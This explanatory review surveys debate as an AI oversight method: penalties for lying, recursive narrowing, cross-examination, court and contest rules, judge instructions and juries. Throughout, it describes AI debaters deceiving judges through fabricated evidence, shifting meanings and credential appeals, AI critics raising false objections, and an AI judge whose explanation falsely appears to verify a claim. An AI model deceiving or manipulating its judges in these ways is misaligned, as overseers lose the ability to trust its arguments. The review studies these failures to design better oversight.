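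Under this rule, debaters gain nothing by inventing evidence, and they have less room for credential appeals. A debater who has read the story is an expert on it, and without quotes the judge would have to take the debater's word. When the judge can read the passage, a debater's claim to know the story well adds nothing. Khan and colleagues also told debaters to point out when an opponent hadn't quoted anything. This criticizes the opponent, but the judge can confirm it in the transcript.

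Verifying a quote shows that the words are in the source, but not that they mean what the debater claims. In the Venus debate, "117 Earth days" would pass the check even if the dishonest debater called it the rotation period. The opponent can usually correct this by quoting the source's label for the figure. Proving that something is missing from a text is harder, since there is no passage to quote.

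Irving and colleagues ran into a similar limit in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed and took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge, which couldn't see the rest. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel and could reveal only pixels that weren't black. Passing a 5 off as an 8 was particularly easy, probably because the honest player couldn't show the judge a black spot where an 8 would have been white.

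The closest thing to a separate test of verification comes from Khan and colleagues, whose AI judges did best when they saw only quotes. That test varied whether judges saw quotes, not whether software had verified them, so it can't be used to measure what verification adds.

### Losing for a lie

Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the debate then ends without answering the original question. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. On that assumption, compelling evidence that one debater lied settles the debate, and any claim that both debaters accept must be true. The judge can then concentrate on one disputed statement, which is often much easier than weighing two whole cases.

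The assumption will often be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change which strategy is best. If an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, no matter how the judge would decide a debate between two liars.

The penalty makes fabricated evidence and false accusations risky. It does less to deter credential appeals, because an opponent can rarely prove that a debater isn't an expert. It also gives debaters a reason to describe an opponent's mistake as a lie, since carelessness carries no automatic penalty. The dishonest debater did this successfully in the debate about the stolen emeralds.

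Michael and colleagues dropped the automatic penalty because honest debaters make mistakes, a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied, and the researchers wanted to see which norms judges would develop by themselves. They therefore asked judges only for the probability that each answer was the one marked correct. They expect a strict penalty to become more useful as debaters get better.

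A further objection concerns training. Early on, both debaters will say many false things, so catching one of them is weak evidence about which answer is right. Suppose opponents expose a false statement by the honest debater in 40% of debates and one by the dishonest debater in 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, and a judge who starts at 50% should become only 56% confident that the exposed debater is defending the wrong answer. Under the log₂ p reward, the debater who exposed the falsehood gains 0.15 bits. If the judge instead awards that debater the whole debate, the gain is 1 bit.

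The honest judge in this example gives debaters little reason to learn to catch errors. The strict judge gives them a strong reason but picks the wrong answer 44% of the time. If training works and honest debaters are eventually caught in an error in only 2% of debates, the ratio rises to 25 and the strict judge is right 96% of the time. So the rule might be useful for rewarding debaters long before it is reliable enough to decide what is true.

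Barnes and colleagues had a related concern that if the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater that lies constantly gains nothing by lying a little less. One person who replied to their writeup suggested that it would gain something, because when both debaters lie, the more blatant liar will usually be caught first. But they added that this depends on how much judges reward correct objections to irrelevant points. The experiments on witnesses suggest that people may give such points too much weight.

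The penalty also has little effect on a debater who is about to lose anyway. If the only outcomes are winning and losing, that debater may as well gamble on a lie or a wild accusation. Irving and colleagues think continuous scores could discourage gambles that make the average result worse, although the judge would then have to supply more information than just who won.

Another difficulty is that a good argument may combine several weak pieces of evidence, some of which turn out to be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They say this needs testing, because people find it hard to judge arguments about probabilities. Neither team ran the same debates with and without the penalty for lying.

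### Narrowing the debate to one claim

Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters in free-text debates could avoid committing to specific claims. Their later rules therefore used recursion, in which each round focuses on one disputed part of the previous round.

Both debaters begin by supporting their positions with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters. Each then lists objections to the other's argument, and the other debater either concedes or challenges each one. A challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until the debaters reach a fixed limit or have nothing left to dispute. The judge then decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

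One of their examples is about prime numbers. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. In the next round, they disagree about whether there are five or four up to 10, and in the round after that, whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The judge can now settle the debate by checking a few numbers. If each round halves the range, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million numbers to one.

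A general attack is of little use in this format. "My opponent doesn't understand prime numbers" takes up part of the 250 characters, and if it is submitted as an objection and becomes the next topic, the debater has to support it with specific claims. A credential is also of little use when the remaining question is whether 9 is prime. However, judges may read earlier rounds for context, and the rules can't prevent impressions from those rounds from affecting the verdict.

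Recursion fails when the honest debater can't tell which part of an argument is wrong, as with obfuscated arguments. Barnes and colleagues were also unsure what a judge should infer when a debater concedes an objection or never raises one. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise even a poor objection if it has a better chance than that. Barnes and colleagues say recursion made problems with ambiguous wording more visible, but they don't report how much recursion alone improved accuracy.

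Mathematicians have since designed protocols, such as prover-estimator debate, for arguments that are too large to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same problems, which are roughly those where small errors in the steps don't change the answer much. Its guarantee is also stronger, because it holds in the worst case and for a stricter definition of optimal play. These guarantees are about the structure of the game and don't cover how well a person would judge the final claim.

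Some theoretical versions of debate leave no room for personal remarks. In the cross-examination protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses, the first debater goes through a computation and states how probable each next step is. The second can only accept or dispute each statement. The first dispute ends the debate, and whoever is right about that step wins. If there is no dispute, the first debater wins. Few of the questions people care about come already divided into steps like these.

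### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

In the debate about primes, the phrase "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous. If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but the dishonest debater has then counted 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, it contains only one. A dishonest debater who never has to choose a meaning can use whichever one suits the current round.

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to prevent this. A debater picks an earlier statement by the opponent and writes a question about it. A copy of the opponent, restored to the moment when it made that statement, answers without knowing what has happened since. The debater may ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater uses as evidence.

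They apply it to the dishonest debater's argument that the iceberg sinks lower when its air escapes, so it displaces more water and the tub overflows. The honest debater could reply, "My opponent is confused about displacement." This is true, but the judge can't check it, and the dishonest debater could say the same thing back.

Under cross-examination, the honest debater instead asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the underwater volume of the ice and air together or of the ice alone.

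| What the copy answers | What the honest debater can now say | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | Water spills only if the total displacement rises, and this argument is only about the ice | Whether the argument says anything about the total |
| Ice and air together | The air doesn't sink lower, because it escapes | Whether air that has left can still push water aside |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | The opponent's argument depends on changing the meaning | The two answers, side by side |
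| Neither, or no clear answer | The opponent won't say what the claim means, even after the question was rephrased | The questions and the replies |

The vague charge of confusion is now a claim about a specific contradiction or gap. The judge still has to follow a little physics, but doesn't have to decide which debater is better at it. The rule also makes feigning confusion about a question less useful, because the opponent can show the judge the evasive reply.

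The copy must come from earlier in the debate because the current version of the opponent has information about which step is under attack and could choose the meaning that protects it. The earlier copy has to choose a meaning without that information, and the honest debater can then attack whichever step the answer makes false.

Choosing among ten answers makes contradictions easier to find but weaker as evidence. Suppose a dishonest debater's copies give one meaning 60% of the time and another 40%. Asking them the question ten times will produce both answers more than 99% of the time. But if an honest debater's copies give a careless answer 5% of the time, asking ten times will produce a contradiction in 40% of cases. If all debaters were like these two, a contradiction would be only about 2.5 times as likely from a dishonest debater as from an honest one. A judge who thinks the question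 was asked only twice would be far too confident that the debater is dishonest.

A reply to the writeup raises a similar problem with a proposed version for people. A debater could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant that even honest people would give different answers, as they might about a tree falling in an empty forest.

In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can do, from problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several practical examples but give no accuracy figures. They couldn't copy their human debaters, so they approximated the rule. One method was to go back and replay the debate whenever a debater's answer surprised the opponent. Another, which they had not tested, used teams of two, in which one partner would leave the room and later answer based on what was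 known when they left.

AI debaters are easy to copy, but training them under this rule may be unstable. A debater would need to give answers that are consistent with those of its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which may be another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium.

The image experiment separately tested a simpler kind of commitment. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit before the game began. In the other, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The table gives the percentage of games the honest player won.

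| Pixels revealed | Liar names a digit first | Any wrong digit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 85% | 60% |
| Six | 89% | 74% |

Commitment clearly helped the honest player, even though the liar could pick whichever of the nine false digits worked best. But both debaters in this experiment could only point at pixels. A debater who can talk has more ways to escape a commitment, such as arguing about what it meant.

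### Making the debaters equal

Other rules are meant to remove differences between the debaters that are irrelevant to the answer. Each rule affects a different kind of credential appeal.

| Rule | What a debater can no longer gain from | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Identical models | A true claim to be more capable than the opponent | Jargon, and false claims that the judge believes |
| Anonymous debaters | A famous name or a reputation from earlier debates | A claim of expertise in the speech itself |
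| Swapped sides | Sounding more expert, when results are averaged over both sides | The same advantage within each debate |
| Simultaneous speeches | Being the only one whose last claim goes unanswered | An unanswered claim by each side in the final round |

Using identical models also helps with cross-examination. Both debaters have the same information, so each can predict how a copy of its opponent will answer. Irving and colleagues suggest also letting each debater see the other's internal computations from earlier steps. This would make deliberate lies easy for the opponent to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

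Michael and colleagues hid the debaters' identities from the judge until everyone had filled in a feedback form. They didn't run a comparison in which the judge knew the identities, so we don't know how much hiding them mattered. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested anonymity more directly, but with groups of AI models that exchange answers and have no separate judge. The models often adopted another model's answer uncritically and sometimes, though less often, clung to their own. Removing the labels that showed a model which answers were its own reduced both tendencies. This is some evidence that identity labels affect AI models, but these labels showed only whose answer it was, not how expert the source was.

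Swapping sides can mean swapping answers or swapping speaking order. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* compared models in its simultaneous debates by having each debater defend both answers in separate debates. Irving and colleagues suggest holding two debates on a question, with each debater speaking first in one, and having the judge decide who did better overall. This doubles the amount the judge has to read.

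Speaking order can matter a lot. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* had four models debate moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. When they took turns, the AI judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could answer the first within the same round and had the last word. That would also be the safest time for a personal attack, because the opponent could not reply.

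But the second speaker may sometimes have had the easier side as well. One model in each of these debates chose its side, often going against its own beliefs to suit a description of the judge's personality that didn't match the real judge. If the model that chose usually spoke first, its opponent would often have been left with the side that models find more convincing. The questions also had no correct answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether speaking second helps a debater who is wrong.

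Moving second also helped in the image experiment, but less when the liar had to commit to its story. With six pixels, the honest player did 14 percentage points better by moving second when the liar could change its story, and 3 points better when it couldn't.

### What courts do

Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally excludes evidence of someone's character when it is offered to prove that "on a particular occasion the person acted in accordance with the character or trait". A similar rule in the Venus debate would stop Alice from using Bob's reputation for carelessness to argue that he misread the data sheet this time, but she could still show the row he misread.

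Rule 608 makes an exception for witnesses, but only for their "character for truthfulness or untruthfulness". The court may let a lawyer ask a witness about past conduct that bears on honesty. If the witness denies the conduct, the lawyer generally can't use other evidence of it to attack the witness's honesty. The exception doesn't cover general incompetence, but lawyers can challenge a witness's accuracy in other ways, such as by pointing out a contradiction.

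Under Rule 702, a witness can qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". The side that calls the expert must also show that the testimony is more likely than not to rest on "sufficient facts or data" and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A credential can qualify a witness to give an opinion, but it doesn't establish that the opinion is right. The jury still hears the credential, though, and Cooper and colleagues' mock jurors seem to have relied on credentials when they couldn't follow the testimony.

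These rules work partly because a trial judge can keep material away from the jury. In most AI debates, nobody filters the speeches, so the judge has already read an insult by the time it should be disregarded. Courts face the same problem when a jury hears an improper question before the judge can rule on it. In the study of innuendo, mock jurors thought less of an expert even when the court upheld an objection to the question. Bhatia and Oaksford likewise doubt that jurors can ignore a witness's bad character when told to. Telling a debate judge to disregard an attack therefore probably won't fully cancel its effect.

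Michael and colleagues note other criticisms of trials as a way of finding the truth, including that the outcome depends on the lawyers' skill and their "tricks, devices, dodges, and strategems". Identical models would be equally skilled but could still use tricks. The researchers consider it an open question whether weighing two hostile accounts of the facts eventually leads to the truth.

### What debating contests do

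Contest rules are closer to those of AI debate in one respect, since the same people hear the speeches and decide who won. An early edition of the World Universities Debating Championships' manual for judges, reproduced in WUDC (2023), tells them to imagine an "ordinary intelligent voter" who is well informed but has no specialist knowledge. Judges should "give little credit to appeals merely to emotion or authority" unless these have a rational bearing on the argument.

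The manual is stricter about jargon. Debaters must explain technical terms, and judges should discount an unexplained example even if they understand it. The manual describes saying "Laffer curve" to most people as "making some clever sounding noises". Judges also may not reward rhetoric on the grounds that an ordinary voter would have fallen for it. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it for the 2026 championships, so the current wording may differ.

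This edition's list of disruptions that the chair should stop includes props, distracting noise and speaking for more than eight minutes, but not insults. But an insult shouldn't earn any credit, because style only counts if it helps to convey a reason. By contrast, a judging guide from CSUN, a university in California, lets a debater interrupt with a point of order when the speaker is making direct personal attacks. The judge then decides whether the speaker has broken the rules. Under the Reagan Foundation's 2026 rules, aggression "is not tolerated", and debaters who use debating jargon get lower scores.

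A contest judge, however, decides who argued better, not which side is true. Under the WUDC manual, judges credit any claim that isn't wildly implausible unless the other side rebuts it. Competitive debaters can therefore gain by making more points than their opponents can answer. In AI debate, by contrast, Irving and colleagues want exposing a flaw in one argument to be enough to win. They worry that judges may find this unnatural and keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that another was misleading.

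### A ban on attacking the opponent

A ban on debaters criticising each other at all might seem simpler. In the debate about *Cosmic Yo-Yo*, it would have stopped the honest debater from calling the opponent's speech "lowkey hilarious". The judge would have lost nothing useful, since the same debater had already quoted the passage that mattered.

But a flat ban would also prohibit true reports of error. In the Venus debate, Alice could still quote the correct figure for the rotation period, but she couldn't say that Bob took his from the wrong row. She couldn't point out that he had offered no quotes, which Khan and colleagues told their debaters to provide. The ban would rule out exposing a lie or a contradiction found in cross-examination, since doing so necessarily criticizes the opponent.

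A ban would probably hurt honest debaters more, because their opponents usually make more errors for them to report. At the rates assumed earlier for checkable contradictions, it would take a legitimate argument away from honest debaters six times as often as from dishonest ones. A dishonest debater could also easily get around the ban by calling the argument confused instead of the person.

A ban could also stop a debater from warning the judge about manipulation. Irving and colleagues consider that a very capable AI might use text to persuade a person to do something dangerous. They hope that short statements would make this hard to do quickly, so the other debater would have time to win by pointing out the attempt.

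## Instructions, training and juries for judges

A debater's warning helps only if the judge handles it sensibly. Suppose Alice says that Bob took his figure for Venus from the wrong row of the data sheet. The judge can treat this as testimony and ask how far to trust Alice, or can check the row without needing an opinion of either debater. Relying on testimony means comparing the debaters, so an insult or a claim of expertise can change the verdict.

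### When AI judges check objections

The most direct evidence on this difference comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, although all its judges were AI models. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. A critic, using the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, a form of consultancy, had no critic. The judge always saw the whole problem and solution, so it could check any objection.

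Debate clearly beat consultancy for three of the five debater-judge pairs. The table gives the gain in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own, and what share of critics' decisions were objections to correct solutions.

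| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic | False objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% | 3.0% |
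| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% | 10.7% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could when it saw only the solution. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present.

One programming task was to build a tree diagram in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The submitted program accepted some impossible totals. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, ticked off a checklist and approved the program. After a critic brought up the minimum possible total, the judge wrote its own test, a tree with three points and a total of 3. The judge rejected the program because it built a tree with a total of 5 instead.

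In another debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was 0. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table that wrongly showed the program treating 0 as a special case, and declared the critic wrong with 99% confidence. A judge's explanation can therefore appear to verify a claim when the judge has not actually verified it.

The evidence that checking made the difference is weaker than the table suggests. Another AI model, Claude Opus, decided which judges had checked, and no person reviewed its labels. The successful judges scored within 3 points of their critics, which would also happen if they had copied the critics. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, we can't tell whether better checking alone would have helped there. The critic's advantage seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a model as strong as the critic, debate's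 gain fell from 14 points to 3, because the new judge did much better without help.

### False objections

The study calls every objection to a correct solution fabricated, but some were probably honest mistakes. One critic worked out the right rule for a puzzle, then misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called the grid illegal. It repeated the objection after the proposer quoted the row. False objections were more common on code (3.0% to 10.7% of decisions) than on puzzles (0.8% to 1.7%). The researchers think this is because a wrong account of what a program does sounds plausible to a judge that isn't running it, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

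A judge who knows a critic's record can learn something from the mere fact that it objects. The strongest critic on code objected to 73% of wrong solutions and 5% of correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 15. The weakest objected to 63% and 16%, a ratio of about 4, and a third of its objections were false.

But these critics had little reason to object falsely. Their instructions for the code tasks described a collaborative review in which both sides could win. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, critics trained to win rarely conceded by the end. If a critic objects to every solution, the likelihood ratio of an objection is 1, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that the critic objected, though a counterexample that the judge can run is still good evidence.

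### Telling a judge to check

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to check everything, but the judge may not comply. The instructions for the code tasks told judges to trace the program themselves and to treat the proposer's defense as potentially biased, yet the gpt-oss judge checked in only 31% of the correctly judged debates that the reviewer examined.

The researchers also tried simpler instructions without these demands. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's score in consultancies rose from 69 to 77, while its score in debates barely changed, at 83 and 85. The gpt-oss judge's score in debates fell from 79 to 73, at least partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the software couldn't read.

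The original instructions may have hurt the Qwen judge because they required it to check for errors without making it better at finding them, and it reported errors that didn't exist. In one debate, both debaters accurately described a correct program, but the judge overruled them because of a supposed bug that the line of code above it prevented.

The study suggests asking judges to name the strongest check that would distinguish the two sides' accounts. This seems more promising than a general instruction to be careful, because an insult doesn't supply such a check, but the researchers haven't tested it. They found that later replies added little. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's first statement gave the same verdict at least 94% of the time. Leaving out the replies would also give debaters fewer chances to make personal attacks, though the replies might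 still be useful in training.

### Feedback and scoring for human judges

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgment, limited attention and limited expertise. Training might reduce bias and inattention, but a few hours of it won't make a judge an expert on the question. No debate experiment appears to have compared trained human judges with untrained ones.

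Michael and colleagues came closest to a training program. After each debate, everyone saw the correct answer and filled in a form about what had happened, and the researchers held feedback sessions. They wanted judges to learn from their mistakes, so that a limited number of debates would show how well experienced players perform. All their judges got this feedback, so we don't know how much it helped. The researchers note that such feedback may not be available when an AI debate system is in use, because the right answer may be unknown.

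Their scoring rule also rewarded judges for being well calibrated. Under the log₂ p rule, a judge who is right 88% of the time when reporting 99% confidence scores −0.81 on average, and would score −0.53 by reporting 88%. While deciding, judges saw a bar graph of the score they would get if each answer were correct. A leaderboard ranked them by average score, but their hourly pay didn't depend on it.

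Judges' final probabilities were off by 11 percentage points on average in debates between people and by 17 points in consultancies. The scoring rule applied to both, so it can't explain the difference. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be too cautious in these debates and too confident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both, despite the heavy penalty. This overconfidence is a serious problem when an attack or an exposed slip pushes a judge from 75% to 99%, as happened in some of the published debates.

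Judges are also slow to learn from feedback about the answer that a tactic is worthless. A judge who moves from 50% to 67% after an empty insult loses so little on average that it would take roughly 130 such debates to distinguish the loss from chance. Participants in the study judged about 22 sessions each, and insults can have decided few of those. Telling judges which tactics had appeared and how often each had accompanied the right answer would probably teach them faster.

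Liu and colleagues gave their judges a practice round with immediate feedback, and the planted rhetoric still influenced verdicts. We can't tell from this whether practice helps, because every judge had the same round and it didn't train them to resist rhetoric. Noticing manipulation and paying attention to physical evidence were associated with better resistance or accuracy in parts of the experiment, but nobody has tested whether teaching either one helps.

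### Extra rounds and checklists

Some judges stop too early. Michael and colleagues suggest rewarding accuracy more, or requiring another round when a judge wants to stop after the first round or right after changing sides. An extra round would give a debater time to answer an accusation before the judge decides. But it would also give the other debater time to make one, so the rule needs testing.

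Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, examined how courtroom judges rely on intuition. According to Liu and colleagues, they proposed checklists and a structured review of several factors to encourage deliberation, and such measures have made different judges' decisions more consistent. But judges can be consistent without being accurate, for example if they all defer to the same impressive expert.

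Liu and colleagues propose adapting the idea to AI debate, but haven't tested it. Before deciding, a judge would assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is valid and how each side answered the other's arguments. A checklist would at least make it obvious when a judge's only evidence is that one debater seemed clever. It might do less about credentials, since Chaiken and Maheswaran found that these can make ambiguous arguments seem better.

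### Why juries might help

Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, that diverse juries may limit judge hacking. A debater can learn one judge's weaknesses, but might find it harder to exploit several judges with different weaknesses. Voudouris and colleagues also warn that a jury whose members share a bias will preserve it.

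To see why, suppose each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. Now suppose the dishonest debater claims to be an expert, which lowers every juror's chance of being right to 40%. The table shows how often a majority vote gives the right answer.

| Number of jurors | No credential appeal | Appeal affects every juror |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
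| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding jurors averages out their independent mistakes, but not the effect of a tactic that pushes them all in the same direction. Once each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger jury is wrong more often. The credential appeal also works better on larger juries, lowering accuracy by 20 points with one judge and by 42 with seven.

Diversity helps if some jurors don't react to the appeal. If the appeal affects only three of the seven, the jury is right 53% of the time, compared with 29% when it affects all of them and 71% when it affects none. Choosing jurors of different ages and nationalities wouldn't help if credentials impressed people of every age and nationality equally.

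Jurors can also share a bias and make the same mistakes in the same debates. If seven copies of one model always give the same verdict, the jury is only as accurate as one copy.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly argues that asking people enough questions will reveal the truth if their errors are random, but not if the errors are systematic. Trained debaters may also steer toward questions that people rarely meet in ordinary life and often get wrong, so a bias that seems rare in testing could become common in debates.

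The institute describes a possible protection in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on a small fraction of questions, chosen by a rule he fixes in advance. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many wrong answers from the judge. However, someone has to decide how large the fraction should be and which questions to measure it against, and the idea is still theoretical.

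### Human juries

Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and juries of AI models. They formed the human juries by combining the verdicts of people who had already judged debates individually.

| Method | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements are statistically significant, but most of the gain came from the debates. Individual judges in the same pool were right about 61% of the time after the debates, so weighting and combining their votes added only about 4 points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 72 groups, which is too small to rule out chance as the cause of a 4-point difference. Still, a gain of about that size is expected, because a majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time would be right about 66% of the time.

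Weighting votes by confidence makes sense when confident judges are more accurate, as they were in this experiment. It could backfire if a tactic makes jurors more confident when it fools them, as the planted rhetoric may have done in the detective debates.

One set of participants discussed a debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes after reading it, but their accuracy didn't improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people instead deliberated with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists confidence weighting, pooling several raters and discussion before rating as open questions, and one experiment of this size doesn't settle them.

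### AI juries

For the AI juries, the researchers told each model to start with either a true or a false general belief about the subject. Each panel had three or seven judges, and one side had a one-judge majority. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, neither kind of voting improved accuracy significantly from start to end. With three judges, accuracy under weighted voting rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three.

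Forcing these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after deliberation, mainly because panels with a correct majority gave up the right answer. Even without forced agreement, judges in the minority often changed sides. The table gives the percentage who did so, split by whether they started with the true or the false belief.

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief | Minority judges with the false belief |
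|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, even though they had been more confident. This could mean that false arguments were more persuasive, or that the instructions made false beliefs more persistent than true ones. The difference may also be partly chance, since one test that adjusted for confidence gives a p-value of 0.22.

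Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, and the change was significant in panels of seven, where deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these panels had started at 61.3% before reading the debate, so the whole process gained them only 3 points. The diverse judges used different models and also played people with different backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

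The researchers didn't try voting with diverse AI panels, which would have tested the case for diverse juries more directly. Their debaters also argued for fixed answers and weren't trained to exploit the jury. Testing whether a jury can resist credential appeals or competence attacks would require inserting them into debates and comparing juries with single judges.
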